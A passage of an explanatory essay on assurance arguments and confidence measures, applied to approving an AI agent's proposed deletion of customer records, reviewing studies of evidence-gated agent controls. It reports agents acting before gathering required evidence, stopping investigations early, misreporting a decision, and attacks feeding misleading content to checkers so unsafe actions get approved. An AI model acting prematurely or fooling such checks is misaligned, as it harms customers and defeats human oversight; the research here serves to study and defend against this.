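They still disagree about what a finished case should contain. Bloomfield and colleagues treat defeaters as temporary, to be refuted or accepted before the case is complete, and their software can hide the refuted ones. They quote a colleague, Shankar, as saying that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate", though they add that evaluators may want to see how the developers dealt with contrary views. For an approval, what the case contains matters more than which form it takes. Either form leads to the same five checks on the deletion, but the approver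 decides before two of them are done and needs to see those two.

### Which doubt to settle first

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, suggest an order for settling doubts when there isn't time to settle them all at once. They work with safety cases for the most advanced AI models, using the positive form of argument. Their order has three steps:

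1. Start with doubts that threaten the logic of the argument, such as a doubt about an inference rule.
2. Then take those that would force the largest changes to the system or the argument if they turned out to be true.
3. Rank the rest by a score.

The score is

(w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort).

Probability is the estimated chance that the doubt is true. Impact is how much refuting the doubt would raise the probability assigned to the main claim. Effort is a rough estimate, from 0 to 1, of the work needed to settle it. The safety team chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ in advance.

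Barrett and colleagues apply this method to the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. They use made-up inputs and set all the weights to 1. One doubt is that new kinds of attack have gone undetected for many weeks in the past. Its score is (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38. A second doubt is that managers under pressure to keep the model online have failed to follow the shutdown procedure. Its score is (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8, or 0.85. The first doubt scores higher, so the team should investigate it first.

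Impact contributes very little to either score, so the ranking is close to one based on probability divided by effort. Barrett and colleagues note that the impact figures are about ten times smaller than the probabilities, and advise teams to test how much the ranking depends on the weights. The method also assumes that the doubts are independent, but one test might settle two of them, or one doubt might make another more likely.

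The deletion doesn't need a score. D4 and D5 both attack inference rules, so they tie on the first step. D4 should come first because, if it is true, the company has no working way to undo any of the deletion and must make a new backup or find another method. If D5 is true, the agent can take the imported records off its list and delete the rest.

### Doubts that nobody listed

None of the five doubts is about the delete command itself. Suppose the agent has written a command that deletes every record marked "inactive", instead of the 40,000 on its list. The company could settle all five doubts in the agent's favour and still lose the records of thousands of real customers.

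If any of the five doubts is true, the approval is a mistake. Concluding that the approval is sound because all five are false is a logical mistake called denying the antecedent. The conclusion follows only if the approval couldn't be a mistake for any other reason. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that this is why negative arguments need careful justification. Under their rules, an author can't conclude that the light isn't faulty merely because every listed reason for a fault is false.

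Positive arguments have the same weakness, since "the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work" may also leave something out. The two forms record it in different places. Bloomfield and colleagues use the separate completeness claim from Assurance 2.0, while Goodenough and colleagues add an undercutting doubt, which in the keypad example is that the engineers may not have identified all the relevant design errors.

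Diemert and colleagues admit that listing doubts only replaces one question with another, "Have all doubts been identified?" Like Rushby, they answer it with an argument about how well people searched for doubts, but they also want the author to tell the people who rely on the system about the doubt that remains. Barrett and colleagues suggest bringing in outsiders whose job is to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

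Goodenough and colleagues reply that every safety case is open to revision when new information arrives, and that their approach just makes this explicit. This is a good answer for a system that engineers will maintain for decades, but a weaker one for a single deletion, because a doubt that occurs to someone the next day comes too late to prevent it.

If the company can restore the records, it might still be able to correct a mistaken deletion. A successful test restore would remove D4, and being able to restore the records would also limit the harm from problems nobody thought of, such as a badly written delete command. This is another reason to settle D4 first. However, a restore can't recover orders placed after the backup or undo anything that happened while the records were missing.

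### When to stop

Even with a good list, an author can keep doubting the evidence, then the evidence for the evidence, and so on. Goodenough and colleagues stop when a claim or defeater is so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible, and more argument wouldn't increase confidence. Deciding when to stop is more a matter of good judgement than of following a rule, and the person deciding is often the author, who may well want the argument to succeed. The main safeguard is that reviewers can see where the argument stops and object if a stopping point isn't obvious.

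Diemert interviewed 19 people who write assurance cases and reports the lack of clear stopping criteria as an open problem with using defeaters. Some of them rely on checklists to judge whether a case is complete. Diemert concludes that any method for assessing confidence should define when the assessment is finished, and gives the example of a method with a fixed set of prompts for each step of an argument, which ends once the author has considered every prompt. A rule like this ends the search, but the author will still miss any doubt that no prompt brings to mind.

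An approver could also stop checking when the next check would add little confidence. In their 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues describe earlier work by Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright in which confidence grows quickly with the first evidence and only slightly with later evidence. These diminishing returns are a reason to stop collecting evidence about known doubts, but they give little indication of whether an important doubt is missing from the list.

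One serious open doubt can be enough reason not to approve the deletion yet, so nobody needs to look for a sixth doubt while D4 is unsettled. The completeness of the list of doubts matters only once the approver is otherwise ready to approve. How much longer to search at that point depends on how much damage a missed doubt could do, which is far less if an engineer has just restored the backup successfully.

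## Baconian confidence and what a count of doubts can show

The evidence has removed three of the five doubts about deleting the 40,000 customer records, so the claim behind the deletion has a Baconian confidence of 3|5. Much of the literature uses the misleading name "Baconian probability" for this grade. An approver in a hurry could easily read 3|5 as 60%, and safety researchers disagree about how much the grade means even when people read it correctly.

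### From Bacon's tables to Cohen's tests

Francis Bacon objected to scientists who drew general conclusions from a list of favourable cases. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) describes the three tables he wanted them to fill in instead. For a study of heat, the first table lists hot things, such as the sun's rays and lightning. The second lists things that resemble them but aren't hot, and the third lists cases where the amount of heat varies. The scientist then looks for a property that is present when heat is present, absent when it is absent, and rises and falls with it. A single counterexample rules a property out. Bacon also hoped to assign "degrees of certainty", but he never explained how.

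The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen worked out the Baconian approach to confidence in the 1970s. He illustrated it with von Frisch's experiments on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put a transparent source of sugar on blue cardboard and checked whether the bees came back to it. But the bees might have been following the shape or smell of the food source, so he varied those as well.

In Cohen's account, each field of enquiry has a list of relevant variables, which are circumstances that have falsified at least one hypothesis in the field. Scientists sort the list so that the variables most likely to falsify a hypothesis come first. They build a series of tests, t₁ to tₙ, in which each test varies one new circumstance as well as all the earlier ones. If tᵢ is the last test a hypothesis passes, the hypothesis has grade i|n.

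Suppose there are three tests for hypotheses about insects and colour. The first varies the shape of the food source, the second varies shape and smell, and the third varies shape, smell and position. If the claim about bees has passed the first two, its grade is 2|3. If a similar claim about wasps has passed only the first, its grade is 1|3, and the evidence supports the claim about bees better.

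Repeating a test can't raise the grade. A hundred more runs of the second test might show that the first run was a mistake, which would lower the grade to 1|3. But they would give no information about position, so the grade can't reach 3|3 without the third test.

### Schum's witness

Cohen was mainly interested in general hypotheses that scientists can test again and again. David Schum, who studied how people reason from evidence, extended the idea to single events and to chains of reasoning. His usual example is a witness who testifies that something happened. Graydon sets out the three steps from the testimony to the event:

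1. The witness believes what they say. This can fail if the witness is lying.
2. The belief matches what the witness saw or heard. This can fail if the witness believes what they wanted or expected to happen.
3. What the witness saw or heard matches what happened. This can fail if the light was poor.

Schum lists questions for each step and counts how many have favourable answers. Suppose a lawyer has settled four of six questions about honesty, three of five about objectivity and three of four about eyesight and hearing. A total of two questions are open after the first step, four after the second and five after the third, so a longer chain leaves more room for doubt.

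The approver relies on the backup log for the deletion much as a court relies on a witness. To conclude from the log that the company can restore the records, the approver has to accept that the log is accurate, that the backup contains the 40,000 records, and that someone can retrieve them. A deletion is also a single event, like the one the witness describes. Schum accepted that nobody can test a witness with a series of increasingly thorough experiments, and that lawyers would disagree about which questions matter most. He still held that the grades only ranked support and that combining them algebraically would be meaningless.

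### How i|n differs from a probability

Goodenough and colleagues adopted the notation from Schum's account of Cohen, but applied it to doubts removed instead of tests passed. They compare the Baconian grade with a probability in an example about a small program with four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an error so blatant that running the block once would reveal it. Suppose the chance of such an error is one in a thousand for each block. Before anyone tests the program, the probability that it has no such error is 0.999⁴, or about 0.996. A successful test that runs three of the four blocks raises the probability to 0.999 and the grade from 0|4 to 3|4. Goodenough and colleagues prefer the grade because it shows more clearly what the test achieved.

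The same example shows that a claim can be very probable before anyone has checked it. An approver might believe that 99% of an agent's deletions are harmless and so give this one a probability of 0.99, while its grade is still 0|5. There are several other differences:

- A probability of 0 means that the claim is certainly false. A grade of 0|5 means only that nobody has removed any of the doubts.
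- A probability of 1 means that the claim is certain. A grade of 5|5 means that no listed doubt is left, and someone may think of a sixth tomorrow.
- The probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 1. A grade of 3|5 for the deletion doesn't give its opposite 2|5, because nobody has shown that either of the two open doubts is true.
- A probability of 2/4 equals one of 1/2. A grade of 2|4 differs from 1|2, because two doubts are open instead of one.
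- More evidence of the same kind can keep raising a probability. If 15,000 successful tests are enough to remove a doubt, another 15,000 add nothing to the grade.

### Graydon's objection

Graydon thinks engineers can reasonably list doubts and explain how they dealt with each one, but he objects to treating a count of those doubts as a measure of confidence.

He first notes that Cohen's grades are ranks, like finishing places in a race, which don't show whether the winner was a second or ten minutes ahead of the next runner. A hypothesis at 4|5 has more support than a similar one at 3|5, because each test includes all the earlier ones. But the step from 3|5 to 4|5 may be much larger or smaller than the step from 1|5 to 2|5, so adding the grades makes no sense.

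When two parts of an argument share no doubts, Goodenough and colleagues add up the doubts removed and the doubts listed. For the deletion, "only duplicates will go" has two of its three doubts removed (2|3) and "the deletion is reversible" has one of its two removed (1|2), so the whole claim gets 3|5. However, Graydon points out that Cohen's comparisons were valid because the doubts were ordered and removing one involved removing others. Neither condition holds for the doubts that Goodenough and colleagues count.

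Without an order, the grade gives every doubt equal weight, although some matter much more than others. Graydon gives the example of a claim that some software meets a safety requirement, supported by test results. One doubt is that the engineers tested the wrong version of the software. Another is that random bit flips in memory corrupted the test report while someone was typing it. Nobody can completely rule out bit flips, but the chance that they changed the report without anyone noticing is extremely small. The grade is 1|2 whether the engineers remove only the doubt about bit flips or only the doubt about the wrong version, even though removing the doubt about the version gives the claim far better support.

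Goodenough and colleagues recognised this problem and answered that developers would not list trivial doubts just to gain credit for removing them, any more than they would pad a safety case with trivial hazards. Graydon replies that honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty differently, using an example from Goodenough and colleagues' 2012 report. The example is a small program with four blocks but only two possible paths through them. After the same successful test, an analyst who lists one doubt per block gets 3|4, and an analyst who lists one per path gets 1|2. Both have one doubt left, and it concerns the same untested code.

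Grades for different kinds of claim also can't be compared, except for the lowest and highest, which mean the same thing everywhere. Cohen observed that whether a bird is mating may matter more than the temperature for hypotheses about plumage, while a patient's medical history may matter more than pregnancy for hypotheses about whether a drug is toxic. He saw no basis for equating a middling grade for one kind of hypothesis with a middling grade for the other. So 3|5 for a deletion and 3|5 for an email to a customer can't be taken as equal support.

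One argument can therefore have a higher count than another but weaker support. Graydon allowed that most doubts might be similar enough in importance for the count to be useful, but that would need evidence, and in 2016 he knew of no study that provided any. He recommended giving the count a different name so that people wouldn't confuse it with Cohen's ranks.

His argument applies to the deletion. The grade is 4|5 whether an engineer removes D5 by comparing the imported records or removes D4 by test-restoring the backup. But the company has a way to undo a mistake in the second case and may not in the first.

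### Splitting one doubt into three

An author can also raise the grade without learning anything. Suppose the company has customers in three regions, and the author replaces D1, the doubt about different people matched as duplicates, with a separate doubt for each region. The comparison of tax numbers removes all three. The grade rises from 3|5 to 5|7, which someone might misread as a rise from 60% to 71%, even though D4 and D5 are still open and nobody has checked anything new.

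The problem gets worse when people calculate with the counts. Duan, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution*, propose turning each grade into a curve over the values from 0 to 1. The beta distribution is a family of such curves whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Duan and colleagues set α to the number of doubts removed and β to the number still open. They measure uncertainty by the width of the curve between its two inflection points, the places where it changes from bending one way to bending the other. As Graydon reports it, the formula when neither number is 1 is

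uncertainty = 2 / (α + β − 2) × √((α − 1)(β − 1) / (α + β − 3)).

For the deletion, α is 3 and β is 2, so the uncertainty is 2/3 × √(2 × 1 / 2), or 0.67. The next table gives the result for this and three other grades.

| Doubts removed | Doubts listed | Doubts still open | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 10 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 20 | 4 | 0.18 |

Splitting D1 into three doubts cuts the uncertainty from 0.67 to 0.40. When exactly two doubts are open, the formula reduces to 2 divided by the number of doubts removed, so an author can make the uncertainty as small as they like by splitting the removed doubts further. If the company operated in 50 regions and the author wrote a doubt for each, the uncertainty would be 0.04.

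The last two rows of the table show a different problem. The share of doubts removed is 80% in both, but the uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.18 even though the number of open doubts rises from two to four. Duan and colleagues intend larger counts to give more confidence because more doubts have been found and dealt with. They have a point, since a long list can result from a thorough search, but the formula gives the same answer if the author only divided the doubts more finely. A narrower curve makes sense for repeated trials of one kind, such as coin tosses, where each adds about as much information as the last, but not for doubts about a deletion, which differ in how much they add.

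Goodenough and colleagues answer much of this in a passage from their 2015 report that Graydon quotes. They advise practitioners to look at the residual doubts, because those represent the work still to be done, rather than the number or fraction of doubts removed. An approver who follows this advice sees the same two residual doubts at 3|5 and at 5|7.

This is good advice, but it works only if the approver reads the actual doubts. The number of open doubts has the same weakness as the fraction, because an author could split D5 into one doubt for each batch of imported records. Reading that nobody has test-restored the backup and that the matching rule may fail on imported records gives the approver two things to check, which the count alone doesn't.

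### Probabilities instead of counts

Other researchers have tried to calculate how probable the main claim is. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022), people must first judge that the argument is sound. They then estimate a probability for each piece of evidence and each assumption, and combine these estimates in one of two ways.

The product method multiplies the probabilities. The more cautious "sum of doubts" method subtracts each probability from 1, adds the results and subtracts the total from 1. Suppose someone has settled D4 and D5, and the approver is 95% confident that the agent will delete only duplicates and 80% confident that the deletion is reversible. The product method gives 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.76. The sum of doubts is 0.05 + 0.20, or 0.25, which leaves a confidence of 0.75. While D4 and D5 are open, the argument isn't sound, and a strict version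 of the method gives the whole claim a confidence of zero.

The results can look alarmingly low for a large argument. With 256 pieces of evidence at 0.99 each, the product is below 0.1. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that their methods probably underestimate confidence, and they advise caution with the absolute numbers. They use the numbers to compare different arguments about the same system, or to find the weak parts of one argument. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they also point out that deleting a branch of the argument along with its evidence raises the calculated confidence. The argument would then need repair, because the remaining claims would no longer be enough to prove the main one.

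A count of doubts has the opposite fault, since it rises when an author adds doubts that are easy to remove. In both cases, someone has to judge the content of the argument before the number is useful. Bloomfield and Rushby make that judgment an explicit first step, which is an advantage.

They adopted this order partly because of Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, who reviewed twelve methods for calculating confidence. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each method's own worked example and then changed the inputs to see whether the answer remained believable. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. (Bloomfield and Rushby say all twelve, but two of the other three had no worked example that could be reproduced, and the third had one that was unsuitable for the purpose.)

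In one of these tests, a system had 21 hazards, and the evidence that engineers had eliminated one of them was almost worthless. The method still rated the support for "all hazards dealt with" at 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.80 when that evidence was good. When Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the rating fell to 0.08. The method uses much more elaborate mathematics, but it has the same fault that splitting D1 showed.

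In another method, confidence that the engineers had found all the hazards barely affected confidence that the system was safe. Lowering the first from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered the second only from 90% to 86%.

There was little evidence for the methods. In the only experiment, 31 master's students rated arguments on a five-point scale. When the students rated the same argument twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point, depending on the type of argument. The method's predictions differed from their ratings by about as much. This is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same students' answers to set up the method. The result also shows at most that the method agrees with students, who may be wrong about which arguments are strong.

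### An ordered series of tests for deletions

AI agents' actions may fit Cohen's conditions better than a reactor or an aircraft does, though none of these researchers was writing about agents. Cohen needed a class of similar hypotheses, a fixed list of tests and some experience of which tests most often prove a hypothesis false. Engineers may build only a few reactors of a given design, and each has its own safety argument. But an agent that cleans up customer databases might propose hundreds of similar deletions a year, with much the same claim each time. These deletions form an action class, a group of similar actions to which the same list of doubts applies. A company could record which doubts turned out to be true and use that record to order the tests.

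Suppose that in past clean-ups the most common problem was a query that ran on an old copy, followed by different people matched as duplicates, live orders, imported records and, least often, a backup that engineers couldn't restore. The series would be:

| Test | New check | Also repeats |
|---|---|---|
| t₁ | The query read the live database (D3) | – |
| t₂ | Tax numbers agree in every pair (D1) | t₁ |
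| t₃ | No live order refers to the records (D2) | t₁ and t₂ |
| t₄ | Imported records match field by field (D5) | t₁ to t₃ |
| t₅ | A test restore recovers the records (D4) | t₁ to t₄ |

The repeats also have a practical purpose. If the agent drops some imported records at t₄ and runs a new query to replace them, the earlier results no longer cover the whole list. Software could run the series in order and stop at the first test that a deletion doesn't pass.

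The deletion of the 40,000 records has passed t₃, so its grade is 3|5 in Cohen's sense too. Another clean-up that has passed only t₁ has a grade of 1|5, and the company can now say that it has less support, though not how much less. The author of a request also can't gain anything by splitting D1, because the list belongs to the whole class and can't be changed for one request.

However, people could reasonably disagree about the order. The series above puts the most frequent problems first, as Cohen recommended. An engineer who cares more about irreversible damage might put the test restore first. Nobody has restored the backup, so the same deletion, with the same evidence, would then pass no tests and score 0|5. The company would therefore have to choose one order and use it for every deletion in the class. Graydon notes that in safety engineering there may be no evidence to settle which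 of two doubts is more important. A company with a good record of past clean-ups would have some evidence, though rare failures such as a useless backup might hardly appear in that record.

A new kind of action is harder to deal with. When an agent first proposes to merge two customer databases, the company has no record of how merges go wrong and no list of tests for them. Even familiar actions can be hard to classify. Software might class a command that deletes every "inactive" record with clean-ups of duplicates because they look similar, but the tests for duplicates don't check whether an inactive customer still has a contract. The record of past problems may also become outdated when the company changes its database or starts using a different agent.

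### Why the size of the harm still matters

If a company approved every deletion that reached a threshold such as 4|5, it would not be taking into account how much damage a mistake could do. Even if the tests met all of Cohen's conditions, the grade would only rank the evidence.

Suppose two deletions of the same class are both at 4|5 because nobody has test-restored the backup. One covers 40 old trial accounts and the other covers the 40,000 customer records. Each has a 5% chance of deleting something the company needs and, independently, a 10% chance that the backup is useless, so the chance of a permanent loss is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. If that loss would cost $2,000 for the trial accounts and $2 million for the customer records, the expected costs are $10 and $10,000. (All these figures are invented.) A threshold of 4|5 would approve both deletions, although it would be reasonable to approve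 the first and test the backup before approving the second.

Bloomfield and Rushby weigh residual doubts in the same way. A probability on its own isn't enough either, since the chance of a permanent loss is the same for both deletions. Graydon and Holloway complain that few of the methods they reviewed came with a clear rule for using the result. Without such a rule, readers can't tell whether 80% confidence is too little to put a system into service, just enough or more than enough.

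If the company required every deletion to reach n|n, meaning that no listed doubt remains open, it would not have to compare intermediate grades. But it would then have to hold a harmless deletion because of a doubt as remote as Graydon's bit flips.

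## Missing evidence as a reason to hold an action

The record of doubts for the deletion has a "No" next to both D4 and D5. The company has neither a test restore of last night's backup nor a comparison of the imported records. These two items are the deletion's evidence gap, meaning the evidence that a proposed action requires but does not yet have. A "No" could mean that someone ran the check and got a bad result, that someone tried to run it and failed, or that nobody tried, and the approver should respond differently to each.

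### Three meanings of "No"

Suppose an engineer restored the backup to a spare machine and the 40,000 records were not there. That is evidence against the deletion, and the approver should refuse it until the company has a backup that works.

Now suppose the engineer wanted to run the test but had no machine large enough. The backup may be good, so the approver shouldn't refuse the action as though the backup had failed the test. The agent can't fix the problem by running more queries, so the approver should escalate the decision to someone who can find a larger machine or has the authority to accept the risk.

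If nobody has tried to resolve a doubt, as is the case for both doubts here, the approver should hold the deletion and have someone run the check. Refusing or involving a manager makes little sense when an hour or two of work would probably give the answer.

| State of the evidence | D4: the backup | D5: the imported records | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the action | The restore ran, but the records were missing | Some customers have two separate contracts | Refuse the deletion as proposed |
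| Sought and not found | No machine was large enough for the test | The contract details were lost when the firms merged | Escalate |
| Nobody has looked | No one has run a restore | No one has compared the records | Investigate |

A search that finds nothing counts as evidence only if it would probably have found what it was looking for if it existed. The search for live orders found none, and this removed D2, because the live database would almost certainly have shown any that existed. But if the approver searches a shared folder for a restore report and finds none, that gives almost no information about whether the backup works.

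Agents can confuse these states. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 had to assess a request to backdate a subscription refund. The model searched for proof that the customer had cancelled and found no record. It correctly issued no refund but reported its decision as "block" when the right answer was "defer". In a real company, that customer might have received a refusal instead of a request for proof.

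### Confidence when a document is missing

In Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, every claim in an assurance case is true, false or uncertain. A claim can be true or false only if strong knowledge supports that verdict, which requires all of the following:

- The evidence consistently points one way, there is enough of it, and people have actively looked for evidence against the claim.
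- Its interpretation is uncontroversial, and people have tried to uncover hidden biases and assumptions.
- It comes from a trusted source with no conflict of interest, or a trusted third party has verified it.
- The methods behind it are recognised and correctly applied, or independent experts have approved them.

The backup log does not meet the first requirement for evidence that the deletion is reversible, because nobody has looked for signs that the backup is unusable.

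Hafver and colleagues also propose a rule for passing these values up an argument. If A is the supporting argument and B is the justification for the step from A to the claim C, then

C = A if B is true; otherwise C is uncertain.

For the deletion, A is "the backup succeeded", and B is the rule that infers "the deletion is reversible" from A. B is uncertain while D4 is open, so C is uncertain too. Similarly, C is unsupported under Bloomfield and colleagues' rules.

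A failed test restore would make B false, but C would only be uncertain, since the company might have another way to recover the records. C's value therefore doesn't show the approver whether the test failed, couldn't be run or never took place, so the record of doubts has to state that separately.

Their worked example is a tool that finds cracks in photographs. The top claim is that the tool is as good as an expert inspecting the structure up close. In tests it matched experts looking at the same photographs, which Hafver and colleagues treat as strong evidence. But nobody has ruled out that experts would find more cracks in person than in photographs, so the top claim is still uncertain.

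Some gaps can be treated as assumptions, but only if there is a reliable way to enforce the assumption, a reliable way to notice and respond when it fails, or someone else who can reasonably be made responsible for it. The company could assume that no new orders will refer to the 40,000 records if it locks those records during the deletion. It could not assume that the backup works, because it would discover a failure too late to respond.

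The rule could be turned into a calculation, P(C) = P(A)P(B) + 0.5(1 − P(B)), where 0.5 represents complete ignorance. If A is certain and nobody knows anything about B, then P(B) = 0.5 and the result is 0.5 + 0.25, or 75%. This is fairly high for a claim that depends on a step nobody has examined. Hafver and colleagues warn against the calculation because it suggests more precision than the knowledge supports. They would accept an argument only if no uncertainty remained, which is a demanding standard, and they had not yet tested the method on real cases.

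Certus, a language that Diemert designed for describing how belief passes through an assurance case, can make belief depend on whether a document exists. An invented expression for D4 might be:

```
RestoreTest is cases
  has @restoreReport -> high,
  otherwise uncertain
```

Belief in the evidence is uncertain until someone attaches a restore report, and then it is high. Diemert's own example is an inspection of the source code for a car's cruise control. When engineers change the code, they detach the old inspection report, and belief in the main claim falls to "skeptical". It rises to "low" once they attach a new report. The same approach would suit backups, since a test of last night's backup gives no direct evidence about tonight's.

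The cruise-control example uses "reject", the lowest level of belief, when the report is missing. This treats a missing document like strong evidence against the claim, whereas "uncertain" distinguishes the two. A bigger limitation is that the expression checks only whether a document is attached. A report of a failed restore would raise belief as much as a report of a successful one, unless the author added a separate condition on the result.

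The software that runs Certus also needs a starting value for anything nobody has assessed. One commercial tool initially treats unassessed evidence as uncertain and unassessed doubts as certainly true. It would therefore treat D4 as certainly true until someone assessed it.

### Holding an edit until the evidence is in

Software can apply a similar check to an agent while it works. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, built a system called ECLoop for agents that fix faults in programs. These agents often change code before they have read enough of it. ECLoop lets them read, search and run diagnostic commands freely, but it can hold an edit or the submission of a finished fix. It works like this:

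1. A language model reads the description of the fault and an outline of the code, and lists what the agent should examine before each kind of edit or submission.
2. Ordinary software links each condition to particular functions or files. It discards any condition that it can't link to something checkable.
3. As the agent works, the software records what the agent has opened, searched and run, and with what result. This record is the evidence state.
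4. When the agent proposes an edit or a submission, the software finds the conditions that apply to that action and that the evidence state does not yet meet. These form the action-specific gap.

The action may run only if its gap is empty. For example, if the agent tries to edit a function, the software might look up the other functions that call it and check whether the agent has read them. If it hasn't, the software holds the edit and returns the unmet conditions. At every step, the agent also receives the global gap, which is everything still missing for the whole task.

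For the deletion, the action-specific gap would consist of two missing checks, the test restore and the comparison of imported records. The agent could run the comparison immediately, but it could not delete anything until both checks were done.

Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults with hidden tests that show whether a fix works. They used two models, each with two kinds of agent software.

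| Agent software | Model | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Tasks gained | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 | 9 |
| mini-swe-agent | MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 | 9 |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 | 16 |
| Codex CLI | MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 | 10 |

The agents also processed 1.4% to 12.1% less text, apparently because they wasted less effort on bad fixes. The gain was about twice as large for the weaker model, so it may be even smaller for models that already investigate well.

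When the model criticised its own finished fix and revised it up to three times, it solved slightly fewer tasks than it did with no review.

Xu and colleagues also tested ECLoop with parts removed, using GPT-5-mini on a sample of 100 tasks. The full system solved 68. It solved 63 when the agent couldn't see the list of missing evidence, and 58 when the agent could see the list but the software no longer held any actions. Holding actions seems to matter at least as much as showing the list, though a difference of five tasks in a hundred could easily be chance.

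ECLoop holds an action on the same target at most three times. After that, it lets the action through and records which conditions were unmet. Without a limit, one impossible or irrelevant condition could stop the agent forever. But ECLoop made results worse on a few tasks, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to the limit, which let through poorly supported edits that turned out to be wrong.

The limit is reasonable for code, because people can test an edit and undo it. It would be a bad rule for the 40,000 records, because the agent could delete them on its fourth attempt while D4 is still open. Three failed attempts to close a gap are a sign that the evidence is hard to get, and the software should then escalate to a person.

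### Acting too early and stopping too early

Lin and colleagues measured how often agents gather enough evidence when nothing forces them to. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 invented cases from areas such as customer service, finance, healthcare and smart homes. Each case has a hidden list of the evidence an agent needs before it acts. Software compares that list with the log of what the agent did and accepts only evidence about the right item. If an agent is refunding one charge, looking up a different charge for the same amount doesn't count.

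In some cases the right decision is not to act, but an agent can't pass them by simply refusing. It has to do the investigation that shows why it should not act, and then stop. Lin and colleagues call this "investigated non-action". The table gives the five settings and the range of success rates across ten combinations of model and agent software.

| Setting | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
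| Judge a given action as allow, block or defer | 86 | 77.9–97.7% |
| Investigate, then do nothing | 175 | 34.3–72.6% |
| Investigate, then take one action | 131 | 31.3–61.1% |
| Take several actions in a fixed order | 132 | 12.1–65.2% |
| Take several actions, some of which depend on others | 132 | 34.1–65.9% |

The agents were much better at judging an action than at finding the evidence for one. In the cases where they should have done nothing, they stopped before finishing the investigation in 21.7% to 62.9% of runs. In the single-action cases, they acted too early in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs in which they tried to act. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had rates of 34.9% for stopping too early and 38.8% for acting too early. When agents acted with all the evidence, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93% of the time.

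These figures don't measure how often agents act harmfully, because an agent that skips a check fails the case even if its action turns out to be correct, and one that stops too early has done no damage. The results also depend on the hidden lists, which the researchers wrote. Two annotators who reviewed 120 of the cases agreed with each other 93% of the time about whether a requirement was necessary, so the lists aren't arbitrary. Still, some agents may have failed for skipping a check that a sensible person would also skip.

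In a further experiment, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the single-action cases and tested three combinations of model and agent software. The agents acted less often than before, but they still acted in 20 to 23 of the 43 cases. In nearly all of those runs, they had queried the tool that should have supplied the record, although the log doesn't show whether they noticed that it was missing.

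Adding a warning that missing evidence does not mean an action is safe made no clear difference, and the agents still acted in 20 or 21 cases. Oddly, they acted in only 6 to 10 cases when the requester said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. Perhaps the claim drew attention to the missing record, or seemed suspicious because the record was missing, but we can't tell from this experiment. The warning's failure matters more to an approver, because it suggests that telling an agent to treat missing evidence as a reason to wait may not be enough. This favours using software to hold the action instead of relying on the agent to wait.

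Lin and colleagues also had agents write something close to a record of doubts. The agents marked each condition as "supported", "missing" or "violated" and cited the queries behind each judgement. Software checked the form of the record but not whether the evidence was good enough. On the 570 cases that required investigation, the success rate rose from 62.1% to 73.7% for Qwen3.8-Flash and fell from 62.6% to 53.5% for Claude Opus 5. It also fell slightly for GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2.

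Three of the four models improved on the single-action cases, which are closer to approving one deletion. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 52.7% to 74.0%, but its success on the most complex workflows halved, partly because some of its runs did not finish. A written record may therefore suit single decisions better than long sequences.

In another version, software gathered much of the evidence automatically. All ten combinations improved, but seven of them by one percentage point or less.

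### Certificates and review queues

An agent can also be wrong about what its evidence contains. An agent that works from screenshots and documents may misread an invoice or accept a false statement on a web page. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) proposes a design in which nothing the agent's model writes counts as evidence. Instead, separate checkers examine the page or document and issue certificates, each recording a particular fact and its source. Each kind of action has a list of facts that need certificates.

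The software allows an action if every fact on the list has an acceptable certificate. If some evidence is missing but the action is reversible, it asks the user. If the evidence contradicts the action, or the software can't establish a required source, it blocks the action. This is close to the distinction between refusing and escalating, but it depends on knowing whether the action can be undone. D4 casts doubt on whether the deletion can be undone, so the software would have no grounds for choosing "ask" until someone had tested the backup.

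In a test with 200 tasks, the system stopped all 140 unsafe actions and completed all 60 harmless ones. In a smaller trial in a live browser, it stopped all 85 unsafe actions and completed about 86% of the harmless tasks. Zhang and colleagues also attacked the checkers with misleading content. Before they made improvements, 15% of the attacks got an unsafe action approved. Afterwards none of 1,700 did, though new kinds of attack might still succeed.

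They also give a limit on the chance that an unsupported statement gets an action approved. It is at most the sum of three things: the chance that the list omits a necessary fact, the chance that something bypasses the software, and the chances of a false certificate for each unsupported fact. Suppose these are 5% for the list, 0.1% for a bypass, and 1% for each of two unsupported facts. The limit is then 7.1%, and most of it comes from the list. (These figures are invented.)

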